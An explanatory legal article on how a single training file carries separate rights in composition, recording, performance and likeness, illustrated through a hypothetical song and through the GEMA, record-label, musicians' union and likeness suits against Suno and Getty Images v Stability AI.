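# Layered rights in AI training data and dataset provenance audits

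## Which separate rights can one training file carry?

A training dataset is the collection of files a machine-learning model learns from. Image generators learn from captioned photographs, language models from web pages and books, and music generators from recordings paired with descriptions. Developers scrape much of this material from the web, and copyright protects a large part of it, as Stober and Dornis point out in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025). Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe the dataset as one stage in a supply chain that runs from creative works to a model's outputs. Choices at one stage have legal consequences at another, so whether an output is lawful can depend on how the dataset was assembled.

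A provenance audit checks where a dataset's items came from and on what terms a developer may use them. An item is one file or document, such as a song, a photograph or a web page. A licence on the dataset does not necessarily cover the items inside it. Audits are hard because a single item can carry several kinds of rights, often with different owners. Each of these layered rights needs its own clearance, which is permission from the right's holder for a stated use.

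Permission from one rights holder does not bind another, because nobody can license what they do not own. Under section 201 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, an owner can split a copyright into parts and transfer them separately, and the new owner of a part can sue over it alone. Under section 202, owning a copy conveys no copyright, so a developer that buys a song download does not thereby get any right to reproduce it. A streaming service licensed to play a recording on demand still needs a second licence for the musical work in that recording, under section 114 of the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*.

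### Four rights in one song

"Tin Harbour" is a hypothetical song released in 2019. Two songwriters wrote the words and music together and agreed to split the song 60/40. A singer who wrote none of it performed it for a record label, a freelance guitarist played on the session, and the producer built the chorus around four seconds of a 1969 soul record. The song is now one audio file in a developer's training dataset.

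The **composition** is the melody, harmony and words, whoever performs them. A cover version copies only the composition. The composition's authors are the composer and the lyricist, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, and they often assign or license their rights to a music publisher. European law gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copying of their works.

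The **sound recording** is one fixed recording of a performance. A record label usually owns or controls it by contract. In the United States it has its own copyright, and its authors can be the performers, the producer who shapes the sounds, or both. Section 114(b) limits the owner's control to copies and reworkings of the actual sounds in the recording, so a new recording of other sounds does not infringe, even if it imitates the original closely enough to fool a listener. Model output that merely resembles "Tin Harbour" therefore does not infringe the label's copyright, though it may infringe the composition if the tune is too close. Copying the audio file into the dataset, however, duplicates the actual sounds. This distinction matters in the lawsuits over the music generator Suno.

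In the European Union, a record label's right is separate from copyright and does not depend on authorship. *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) gives record producers the exclusive right to control copying of their recordings, in whole or in part. Lawyers call such rights related rights.

The two systems differ most on the **performer's right**. The same European directive gives performers their own exclusive right over the reproduction of their recorded performances and over making them available on demand. The session guitarist holds this right as fully as the featured singer. Both can transfer it by contract, and labels generally ask them to, but the directive leaves the rules on transfers and licences to national law. A later directive on copyright in digital markets (European Union, 2019) adds some protection after the transfer. Performers must receive appropriate and proportionate pay, and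 they can revoke an exclusive licence if nobody exploits the work.

American copyright law gives performers no equivalent exclusive right over a recording they agreed to make. A performer's claim rests on contract or on being one of the recording's authors. The guitarist on "Tin Harbour" could have a claim as an author. An employer automatically counts as the author of an employee's work, but the guitarist was a freelancer. Commissioned work counts as work made for hire only if the parties agree so in writing and the work falls into one of the categories listed in the U.S. Code's *Subject Matter and Scope of Copyright* (2024), such as a translation, a compilation or part of a film. Sound recordings are not listed by name. A transfer of copyright ownership also needs a signed document, under section 204 in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*. If the guitarist signed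 nothing, the label may have overlooked a co-owner of the recording.

The chain of title is the series of contracts that shows how a right passed from its first owner to the present licensor. The chain can also expire, because American authors can end a grant of rights in their work during a five-year window that generally opens after 35 years, whatever the contract says. This right does not cover works made for hire. For grants that the two songwriters signed in 2019, the window opens in about 2054.

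**Likeness** is a person's recognisable face, voice or name. It belongs to the person shown or heard, regardless of authorship. In the United States, protection comes mainly from state right-of-publicity law, and some states also have statutes on biometric data such as voiceprints. In Europe, it comes from national personality and privacy laws and from data protection law.

Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, show how far a voice claim reaches. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency had licensed a composition and hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler's version of it. Under Section 114(b), such an imitation does not infringe the recording copyright, but the court let Midler sue over the deliberate copying of a famous voice to sell cars. In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), a label had licensed a sample of Debra Laws's recording for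 use in another song, and the court held that federal copyright law displaced her publicity claim. An American voice claim therefore looks stronger against an imitation than against licensed reuse of the recording itself. Neither decision settles whether a singer has a claim when a model trains on her recording and then produces an imitation.

### Layers, nesting and shares

The composition, the recording, the performances and the singer's voice are layers, meaning different kinds of right in the same song. The 1969 soul record is a nested work, meaning one that sits inside another and has its own layers. Owning a new work gives no new rights in the old material. The House of Representatives report printed with section 201 describes copyright in a derivative work as independent of the rights in anything it incorporates. The label behind "Tin Harbour" can therefore have the right to license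 its own recording for training but not the four-second sample in it. Even if the producer cleared the sample in 2019, that permission was for use in a song. A licence to train a model on the sample would have to come from its owners or from a contract broad enough to include training.

A sample's age and length also affect which rights apply. The University of Oregon's *Sound Recordings* explains that American recordings made before 15 February 1972 had no federal copyright until Congress extended protection to them in 2018. Before then, only some states protected them. The composition on the same record always followed separate rules. In *Pelham* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that even a very short sample reproduces a recording if a listener can still recognise it. American appeals courts disagree on whether a trivially short sample infringes.

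Shares are portions of one right with several owners, like the 60% and 40% of the composition. In the United States, people who intend to merge their contributions into a single whole create a joint work and co-own its copyright. Each co-owner can use the work or license it non-exclusively without asking the others, but must account to them for the profits. Unless the two writers have agreed otherwise, the one with 40% could therefore grant a developer a non-exclusive training licence without the other's consent, and would owe the other 60% of the proceeds. An exclusive licence counts as a transfer of ownership, so neither writer can grant one over the whole composition alone.

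The EU has no common rule on whether one co-author can license a joint work. Under Section 8 of Germany's Copyright Act, joint authors hold the right of exploitation together, so a licence needs the consent of all, though none of them may refuse unreasonably. Article L113-3 of France's Intellectual Property Code requires co-authors to exercise their rights by common accord and sends disagreements to the civil courts. A licence from one co-author that covers copying in California may therefore leave the same developer open to infringement claims in Germany or France.

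The table sets out what the single file of "Tin Harbour" carries.

| | Entry | Relation to the song | Holder in the example | Basis in the United States | Basis in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Composition, 60% | Layer, one share | First writer | Copyright; either writer can license non-exclusively | Copyright; national law on co-owners |
| 2 | Composition, 40% | Layer, one share | Second writer | As entry 1 | As entry 1 |
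| 3 | Recording of "Tin Harbour" | Layer | Record label | Copyright in the actual sounds | Record producer's right |
| 4 | Sampled 1969 recording | Nested work | A different label | Federal protection since 2018 | Record producer's right |
| 5 | Composition on the 1969 recording | Nested work | The songwriter's heirs | Copyright | Copyright |
| 6 | Featured singer's performance | Layer | Singer, unless transferred | Contract, or co-authorship of the recording | Performer's right |
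| 7 | Session guitarist's performance | Layer | Guitarist, unless transferred | Contract, or co-authorship of the recording | Performer's right |
| 8 | Singer's voice | Layer | Singer | State publicity and biometric law | Personality, privacy and data protection law |

This list is incomplete, since the musicians on the 1969 record gave performances too. But it shows that the number of permissions depends on where the copying happens. In the United States, four copyright licences might cover it: one from either writer, one from the label and two for the sample. That assumes the label's contracts with the singer and the guitarist are in order and extend to training. In Germany, the developer also needs a licence from the second writer and must be able to trace the performers' rights to whoever claims to license them.

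### What the copyright exceptions excuse

A developer may not need some of these permissions. In the United States, fair use excuses some unlicensed copying. Courts decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In 2025 two district courts ruled for Anthropic and Meta on the use of books to train language models, although the judge in the Anthropic case did not extend the ruling to pirated copies that the company had kept in a central library. The EU instead has specific exceptions for text and data mining, which the 2019 directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 extends a similar exception to anyone, including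 companies, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, a machine-readable notice is one way to reserve the use.

The European exceptions apply to the copying of works, recordings and performances, which include entries 1 to 7. They do not cover making the song available to the public afterwards. Copying the file copies all seven entries at once, so a valid opt-out by any one holder should be enough to take the whole file outside Article 4, even if the other six do not object.

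Whether generative training counts as mining is in dispute. Stober and Dornis argue that it does not, because mining extracts knowledge from data, while a generative model learns the distribution of its training data in order to produce more material like it. They acknowledge that the prevailing European view is against them, and the definition of mining gives them little support, since it covers any automated analytical technique and mentions patterns and correlations only as examples. The Court of Justice has yet to decide. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Szpunar (2026), in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, took the view that training involves reproduction and tested it against the mining exception. But according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar also advised the judges not to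 answer the questions about training. One reason was that there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

None of these exceptions covers entry 8. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so a developer would have to defeat a state-law publicity claim on other grounds, such as the displacement argument that succeeded against Laws. In Europe, the 2001 directive leaves privacy and data protection law unaffected, and Article 28 of the 2019 directive requires anyone who processes personal data under it to comply with data protection law. A recording of an identifiable singer's voice is personal data, so the developer needs a lawful basis for processing it even when the mining exception covers every copy of the song.

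## How did one music generator lead to separate lawsuits over each right in a song?

Suno is an American company that sells a music generator. A user types in lyrics or a description, chooses a style and gets two finished recordings within seconds. Free accounts can make ten songs a day, and a $10 monthly subscription buys 500 songs a month. Suno trained its models on millions of complete recordings and admits that it took training audio from YouTube.

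Each of those files held the same layers as "Tin Harbour": a composition, a recording, performances and a voice. One download copied them all, but a claimant can sue only over a right it holds, so different claimants sued over different layers. A collecting society sued Suno over compositions, record labels sued it over recordings, and *Isbell v. Suno* concerns likeness. The musicians' union sued over performances, but it sued record labels, not Suno.

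### The composition: GEMA v Suno

GEMA, Germany's collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". On 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled largely in GEMA's favour. Suno did not dispute that it had trained versions 3.5 and 4 of its model on all six songs.

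GEMA claimed rights only in the music, meaning melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, and told the court that its claims did not cover the lyrics. It submitted the commercial recordings only to illustrate the compositions. Suno objected that GEMA held no performers' or record producers' rights. The court dismissed the objection as irrelevant because GEMA had not asserted those rights.

GEMA had already won a case about lyrics in November 2025, when the same court ruled against OpenAI for storing and reproducing them. OpenAI has appealed. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the Suno case as the next step, into the society's core business of licensing playable music. Leaving lyrics out of the Suno case also suited the evidence. GEMA's staff typed the original lyrics into Suno, so finding them in the output would have proved only that the model repeated its prompt. A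 matching melody could not have come from the lyrics they typed.

Before ruling on training, the court had to establish that GEMA was entitled to sue. Between September 2024 and October 2025, GEMA had signed supplementary agreements with the songwriters or their representatives that gave it the exclusive right to use their music in AI systems. Frank Farian, who wrote the music of "Daddy Cool" and co-wrote "Rasputin", had died. Farian's daughter and former manager signed under a power of attorney, and the manager had to testify that Farian meant it to outlast his death. The son of Fred Jay, another "Rasputin" writer, proved his position with a will.

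Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" have three co-authors, one of whom had not signed a licence to GEMA. Under the German rule on joint works, the other two could not grant GEMA an exclusive licence on their own. But any co-author may act alone to stop an infringer, and the court held that the two could authorise GEMA to seek an injunction for them. GEMA asked for information and damages on only the other four songs. Bega's "Mambo No. 5" builds on an older piece by Pérez Prado, whose successor had not signed either, so GEMA claimed only the refrain, which Bega and a co-writer had added. The court found that the refrain borrowed only a generic riff from Prado, and treated the refrain as a work of its own.

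All this was for six famous songs whose writers or heirs wanted to cooperate. Suno suggested that the writers might already have transferred their AI rights to someone else, but it gave no specifics, and the court did not pursue the point. A developer seeking a licence would want to know whether they had.

### How GEMA showed that the model had kept the songs

A model has memorised a training item if it retains the item closely enough to reproduce it. GEMA could not inspect the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it used Suno's outputs to argue that the model had memorised the songs. Its staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a broad style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times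 for each of the other songs. For each song, GEMA then submitted the output that most clearly resembled the original.

The judges listened to the originals and the outputs at a hearing in March 2026 and concluded by elimination that the music must be in the model. The songs were in the training data. The prompts could not have supplied the tunes, because the same lyrics fit many different melodies, even though they fix the number of syllables and influence the stresses. The matches were too long and complex to be accidental, and Suno did not argue that they were.

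Suno argued that its parameters were too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA only had to show that the model had retained six songs. Suno also argued that GEMA had provoked the resemblance by making 338 targeted attempts. The court replied that repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the output, since the model and the odds stay the same each time.

That is correct, but many attempts make at least one match more likely. If a model reproduced a tune once in every hundred prompts, 176 prompts would have an 83% chance of producing it at least once. This hardly weakens the finding of memorisation, because a model that had not retained the tune would be very unlikely to produce it even once in 176 tries. But with so many attempts, six selected outputs are little evidence of how often ordinary users get such results. GEMA maintained that its other prompts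 had also produced infringing outputs.

The prompts were also more specific than they look, because Suno had paired each recording with metadata such as title, genre and lyrics. Entering the original lyrics gave the model no musical instruction, but it did point to one particular training item. Suno told the court that a prompt containing rare metadata tends to bring out music similar to the songs that carried it. The court also cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues. *Bob's Confetti* prompted Suno's model with nonsense words that imitated the sound and rhyme of a song's lyrics, and the model produced music close to the original. Lyrics seem to retrieve the stored song, so prompting with them is a good way to test memorisation but doesn't show what the model produces in everyday use.

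The court treated memorisation as copying. German law defines a copy as any physical fixation that people can perceive, directly or with a device. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards much of the original data but still counts as a copy. Suno's provider kept the models on servers in Germany, so German law applied to that copy.

Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court gave two independent reasons why the exception for text and data mining did not protect Suno. First, the exception covers copies made to analyse works, such as files converted into a machine-readable format, but a song retained in the finished model serves no further analysis. Second, the exception requires lawful access, and Suno had circumvented YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that hides the media file's address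 to prevent downloads. A developer could avoid the second problem by buying the files, but the first would still apply.

GEMA had also argued that Suno made the songs available to the public on demand. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court dismissed this claim because getting an output could take up to 176 identical prompts, so the public could not count on access at a time of its choosing. GEMA succeeded instead under a broader right of communication to the public.

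### Why a Munich court ruled on American fair use

Suno trained its models in the United States and argued that a German court had no jurisdiction over that training. The court relied on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act, which lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before one court, and read it as covering infringements abroad. Reed Smith (2026) notes that only collecting societies can use this route, so a label or publisher could not.

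The Munich judges applied American copyright law, including fair use, to GEMA's claim over copying in the United States. An EU regulation known as Rome II requires courts to judge an infringement of intellectual property under the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. The judges researched American law themselves and refused Suno's request for an expert.

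All four fair use factors went against Suno:

- **Purpose of the use.** Suno's outputs served the same purpose as the originals, which is listening to music, so the court saw nothing transformative in the use. The court added that circumventing the rolling cipher was a further point against Suno.
- **Nature of the work.** Songs are creative works, which copyright protects most strongly.
- **Amount taken.** Suno copied the songs whole. American courts have accepted whole copies that stay hidden inside a technical process, but these songs resurfaced in the outputs.
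- **Effect on the market.** A free output that closely resembles a song can replace it. The burden of showing otherwise lay with Suno, and the court found that it had not met it.

Suno's best precedents were the 2025 American rulings in favor of Anthropic and Meta on training with books, but the Munich judges distinguished them on the facts. The writers suing Anthropic had not alleged that its model reproduced their books, and an expert trying to extract text from Meta's model had obtained no more than 50 words at a time. Both American judges had indicated that substantially similar outputs could change the result. On this reading, whether training is fair use depends on what the trained model can be made to produce, which a developer cannot know when it assembles the dataset.

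The reasoning is weak because GEMA challenged the training copies under American law and used the outputs only as evidence of what the training had done. An American judge could accept that evidence and still give more weight to the millions of recordings the model does not reproduce. The Munich court refused to weigh the case that way and held that the serious infringements before it were the core of the dispute, however rare Suno said they were.

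The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, to stop storing them in its models in Germany, and to stop offering those models there. It also barred the infringing outputs. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. GEMA can enforce each injunction provisionally if it posts security of €150,000. It is uncertain whether the order on training in the United States will have any effect, because the court accepted that a state can enforce rulings only on its own territory.

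The judgment was not final when the court published it. Morrison Foerster expects an appeal to focus on the finding that GEMA's prompts were simple and open-ended. The jurisdiction ruling and the fair use analysis are also untested. In the OpenAI case, an appeal court will have to decide whether memorisation counts as copying. The Munich judges declined to refer the European questions to the EU's Court of Justice. That court may not settle them soon, because Advocate General Szpunar advised it to leave the training questions in the Google case unanswered.

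### The recording: the labels' two cases

The major record labels sued Suno in a Massachusetts federal court in June 2024. Warner settled in November 2025 and agreed to a licence, while Universal and Sony continued the suit. The labels' first complaint named 560 recordings. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the labels say these were only examples, because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on.

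The labels then got access to the training data through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, and tried to add 61,026 works to the case. In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused and suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, more than a hundred times the number in the first complaint.

GEMA and the record labels needed different kinds of proof. GEMA used outputs to show that compositions remained in the model. The labels rely on the copying of their files, which they can show by matching their catalogues against Suno's dataset. Outputs would help them less, since imitating a recording does not infringe its American copyright. This also limits how much the labels can draw on GEMA's Munich case.

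Their second complaint makes three claims. The first two are for infringement of recordings made since 1972 and infringement of older recordings. The third is for circumvention under section 1201(a) of the copyright statute, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a work.

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) summarises the answer Suno filed on 20 October 2026. Suno admits that it obtained training audio from YouTube with the downloading tool YT-DLP, but denies that this was unlawful. Its main defence is fair use. It argues that any copying took place in a back-end process that the public never sees, in order to make a new product. It also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

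Suno also says it does not know whether the labels own the 60,202 recordings, and it pleads that some registrations are invalid. Proving ownership could be laborious, because a label's title depends on its contracts with everyone who may count as an author of the recording, including freelancers like the guitarist on "Tin Harbour". The labels can use the dataset to prove that Suno had a file, but they need their own paperwork to prove ownership.

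The fair use dispute will probably depend on market harm. Since the labels cannot easily argue that Suno reproduces their recordings, they rely on a theory called market dilution, which holds that a generator harms the originals by flooding the market with competing music, even if no single track copies them. American judges disagree about this theory. The judge in Meta's case thought such harm could defeat fair use but ruled for Meta because the authors had no evidence of it. The judge in Anthropic's case counted only outputs that substitute directly for a particular work.

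The labels cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily new uploads in July 2026. This shows a rise in the supply of AI tracks but not how much people listen to them, so the labels will need evidence that these tracks take audience or income from their own.

The circumvention claim depends on how the court classifies the rolling cipher. American law forbids bypassing an access control, but for measures that only prevent copying, it bans only the trade in circumvention tools. Suno told the Munich court that the cipher is a copy control because anyone can stream the videos freely. The Munich judges disagreed and cited several American decisions that treat the cipher as controlling access. Their ruling has no direct legal effect in Massachusetts.

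On 30 October Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the second case until there is a ruling in the first on whether the training was fair use. Under the first case's new schedule, expert reports are due in January 2027 and motions that could decide the case without a trial on 22 June 2027 (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

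### The performance: the musicians' union against Universal and Warner

In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents instrumentalists, sued Warner and Universal. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), the union alleges that the labels licensed recordings for AI training without paying or informing the musicians who played on them. The claim against Warner follows its licensing deal with Suno, and the one against Universal concerns a deal with Udio, a rival music generator.

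American session musicians have no exclusive performer's right to assert in a copyright claim against Suno, but those who played under the union's labour agreement have a contract claim against the labels, which made promises to them.

The union relies on Article 21(a) of that agreement, its "new use" clause. In the American music business, a new use is one outside the purpose for which the musicians made the recording. A guitarist gets a fee for playing on an album, for example, and is owed a further payment if the label later licenses the track for a film. The union argues that training a model is also a new use. The labels reply that the union should seek payment for AI training by bargaining over the labour agreement, not by asking a court to find it in the existing text.

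Both positions are plausible. Supplying a recording as training data is plainly different from selling it to listeners, and new use clauses exist to cover income that nobody foresaw at the session. But these payments normally follow a rate the union has already negotiated for the other medium, such as film or television. If no rate exists for AI training, the labels can argue that the parties have not yet agreed on anything a court could enforce. Much depends on whether the clause restricts every use beyond ordinary releases or only requires the label to pay rates set elsewhere.

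The union therefore needs different evidence: the licensing deals, a list of the recordings the labels supplied and the session records that identify the players. Nobody needs to examine Suno's model or prompt it for outputs. A dataset audit could provide the list of recordings, but it would not reveal which players worked under a union contract.

If the union wins, the labels will probably have to pay money and provide information. Suno's licence would normally remain valid. Musicians who played outside the union's agreement would gain nothing, even if they played on the same track as musicians it covers. In the EU, a guitarist who never transferred the performer's right to the label could sue the developer directly.

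### The likeness: Isbell v Suno and Lehrman v Lovo

*Isbell v. Suno* rests on the state-law right of publicity. A claimant who has signed away both the composition and the recording can still bring a publicity claim, but must show that the defendant used an identity the law protects.

To show that a music generator used their identity, a singer bringing a publicity claim could point to an output in which listeners recognise their voice, or to the presence of their recordings in the training data. Evidence from the training data may be easier to get now that discovery has opened Suno's dataset to the labels, but it proves less. Publicity law developed around advertisements and merchandise that show or imitate someone to the public, so it is doubtful whether training on a voice uses the singer's identity if no output resembles it.

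In reply, Suno invokes the First Amendment, which protects speech against government restriction, including through state publicity law. Songs are protected expression, and American courts often allow films, books and other works to portray real people without their consent. California's courts ask whether a work transforms the likeness into something new or mainly sells a literal imitation. Under that test, Suno has a strong argument when a user's song has new words, a new tune and a voice that merely fits the genre. Its argument is weaker when a track appeals mainly because it sounds like a particular singer.

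A federal court in New York decided *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a case about speaking voices, in July 2025. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr after being assured that the recordings would be used only in limited ways. They alleged that Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration, had used the recordings to clone their voices and offered the clones to customers under invented names.

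The judge dismissed the claim that the clones infringed copyright in the recordings, since they only imitated the original sounds. The judge also dismissed claims under federal trademark law, but let the actors proceed under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The judge accepted that a digital replica can count as the person's voice under that law. Claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices also went ahead.

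The decision supports the idea that an imitated voice is protected where the recording is not, as *Midler* suggested decades earlier. But it is of limited use to a claimant against Suno. It was a preliminary ruling that only let the claims go forward, and it applied a New York statute. Lovo also sold each clone as a distinct voice that customers could select, which linked the product directly to a person. Suno's users choose a style and the singer's gender, and Suno told the Munich court that it restricts the use of artists' names in prompts, so a claimant has to connect a particular output to a particular singer. A song also has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a narration tool.

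### What a licence from every label would change

The table sets the four disputes side by side.

| Right | Claimant and defendant | Legal basis | Evidence | Defence | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | GEMA v Suno | German copyright law for the model and outputs; American copyright law for the training | Six songs in the training data; outputs that recognisably match them | Fair use; data-mining exception; GEMA provoked the outputs | GEMA largely won on 31 July 2026; judgment not final when published |
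| Recording | Universal and Sony labels v Suno (Warner settled) | American copyright in the recordings; ban on circumvention | Files in Suno's training data; Suno's admission about YouTube | Fair use; copyright misuse; challenges to ownership and registration | First case: motions due June 2027. Second: Suno asked for a pause on 30 October 2026 |
| Performance | American Federation of Musicians v Universal and Warner | "New use" clause, Article 21(a) of the labour agreement | Licensing deals and session records | Payment is a matter for bargaining | Union sued in June 2026 |
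| Likeness | Isbell v Suno | Right of publicity | Would need to show use of the claimant's identity | First Amendment | Suno has invoked the First Amendment |

If Suno had obtained a valid training licence from every label before copying anything, the labels would have no infringement claims. They would probably have no circumvention claim either, because the American statute defines circumvention as bypassing a technological measure without the copyright owner's authority. A licence signed after the copying would protect Suno less unless the labels also released their past claims, as parties to a settlement usually do.

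If Suno had licensed the recordings from the labels, GEMA's claim would survive, because those licences would not cover the compositions. Some of the court's reasoning would no longer apply, since Suno would have had lawful access to the files and no need to rip them from YouTube. But its findings on fair use and data mining would stand, because it counted the first fair use factor against Suno before it considered the stream-ripping, and its main objection to the data-mining defence was that the model retained the songs.

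If a singer brings a likeness claim only because Suno copied the recording for training, a licence from the label would help Suno argue, as Sony did in *Laws*, that federal copyright law displaces the claim. If the singer objects to an output that imitates their voice, the licence would be a weaker defence, because the label has no right over imitations to license. Suno would then need a licence from a label whose contract with the singer also gave it the right to license the voice.

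The union's claim against the labels would also survive. It arises because labels grant training licences, so if every label granted one, the dispute would extend to every recording made under the union's agreement. Suno would have permission to use the guitarist's performance, but the guitarist would still be arguing with the label about payment.

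## What does a licence for a stock photograph leave out?

Licences from every record label would not have resolved the songwriters' claims against Suno, and a licence from a photo agency leaves similar gaps. Stock photographs are pictures that an agency keeps ready to license, usually for purposes nobody had in mind when they were taken. Developers want them because they are technically good and have detailed captions, which help an image generator connect words with pictures.

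Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture of a woman at a café table, with a mural on the wall behind her. The photographer owns the copyright in the picture, the woman has rights in her likeness, and the painter owns the copyright in the mural. The café's owner may also have set conditions for photography on the premises. An agency can license the photographer's copyright, but it needs separate releases for the other people's rights and conditions.

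### From the photographer to the customer

The photographer's contract with the agency is called the contributor agreement. In the English High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith described how Getty Images, one of the largest agencies, builds its collection. Getty buys some archives outright, employs staff photographers and pays freelancers a day rate to cover events. It also takes exclusive licences from outside contributors, and estimates that more than 50,000 have granted them over several decades.

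Under one version of the agreement, from between 2007 and 2011, the photographer gave Getty a worldwide exclusive right to market the pictures and to sublicense their reproduction. Getty could let others adapt most of them for any purpose, and it controlled legal claims over them. The grant does not mention machine learning. Training involves reproduction, so Getty could argue that the grant covers it, but a photographer could reply that neither side had training in mind at the time.

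Getty gives its customers far fewer rights than it gets from the photographer. Its standard customer terms forbid using a picture, its caption or its keywords for machine learning unless the contract expressly allows it. Under those terms, an advertising firm that has paid for the café picture can print it on a billboard but cannot add it to a training dataset. A developer needs its own deal with Getty, which can grant only the rights the photographer passed on.

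The woman's consent comes in a model release, a document in which the person shown agrees to commercial use of the picture. Agencies normally require one for "creative" pictures, which photographers shoot for advertising and illustration. They usually don't require one for "editorial" pictures of real people and events, which they license only for news and commentary. A developer could therefore have full copyright permission for a red-carpet portrait but no consent from the actor in it. Getty trained the image generator it launched in 2023 on its creative library.

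A property release is the equivalent document signed by the owner of a recognisable building or object. The café's owner usually has no copyright in the look of the room, so the release mainly protects the agency against complaints about trespass, broken conditions of entry or trade marks. It does not cover the mural, for which the agency needs the painter's permission unless an exception applies. German law lets anyone photograph works that stand permanently on public streets and squares, but this would not cover a mural inside a café. The British exception covers buildings and sculptures in public places but not paintings.

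### One claimant for 50,000 photographers

Getty sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in January 2023. Stability's models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Stability admitted that one English-language part of the list includes about 12.3 million items from Getty's collection.

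In England an exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, but it normally has to bring the copyright owner into the case. Getty would have had to bring in tens of thousands of photographers. It proposed instead that one contributor's company, Thomas M. Barwick, Inc., should represent all those who had licensed their work to Getty exclusively, but the High Court refused in January 2025.

Freshfields' *Getty v Stability AI* explains what was wrong with the proposal. Getty had defined the group as owners whose copyright Stability had infringed, so nobody could say who belonged to it until the trial was over. If Getty lost, it would be unclear which photographers the judgment prevented from suing again. The court also thought identifying the owners whose pictures had gone into training would be "practically impossible without significant resources". The court would have accepted a group defined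 by particular licence agreements, because Getty could list the contracts without first working out what Stability had copied. But Getty suggested this only at the hearing, too late to be fair to Stability.

Soon afterwards the court let Getty proceed without the photographers under a different rule. According to Freshfields' *Getty v Stability AI* (2025), Getty had to promise to indemnify Stability against any later claim by a photographer covered by the listed agreements. It also had to take reasonable steps to enforce the clause that gave it control over such claims. The ruling was procedural, so Getty still had to prove its rights in the pictures.

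### Proving title to one picture at a time

Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped its claim over the training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the models in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an infringing copy. The judge rejected that claim on grounds other than Getty's title, but she still examined the title in case a higher court disagreed with her.

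The parties had agreed to test ownership on 28 works: eleven samples and seventeen others that Getty had named in its infringement case. Stability accepted that copyright existed in all the works Getty still relied on at the end of the trial and contested Getty's ownership of only five.

Two of those five showed storm clouds over the Gabba, a cricket ground in Brisbane. Mark Kolbe took them in November 2015. Getty argued that its subsidiary Getty Images Sales Australia employed Kolbe at the time, and that the copyright had passed from there through the group to the American company that was suing. But the only employment contract, from 2002, was with a different Getty subsidiary, and Getty's personnel database listed the Sales company as Kolbe's employer from 1998, eight years before that company existed. The judge held that Getty had not proved title. The copyright may well have belonged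 to the other Getty subsidiary, so the gap in the chain of title could lie within one corporate group.

Getty kept the other three. The paperwork for a picture of the singer Glen Campbell was also puzzling, because the photographer had signed a confidentiality agreement with Getty's parent company and no employment contract with the claimant survived. The judge accepted the word of a Getty manager who knew which company paid the Los Angeles photographers.

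Six of Getty's seventeen chosen works dropped out, two for lack of title and four because Getty withdrew them. This doesn't give an error rate for the archive, because the works weren't chosen at random and Getty may have withdrawn the four for reasons unrelated to ownership. But even with its own personnel records, a legal team and ample notice of which pictures it would have to defend, Getty could not prove who had employed one long-serving photographer, and a developer checking scraped pictures has none of those records.

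Getty could sue over pictures from outside contributors only if it held an exclusive licence, so the High Court examined fourteen sample agreements. New York law, which governed most of them, allows an exclusive licence to several companies at once, but English law does not, even if one parent controls them all (HSF Kramer, 2025). Getty's agreements up to 2011 defined "Getty Images" to include its affiliates, so they were not exclusive licences under English law. Agreements from June 2014 onwards added a sentence letting Getty sublicense to those affiliates. That would have been pointless if the affiliates were already licensees, so the judge treated the later agreements as exclusive.

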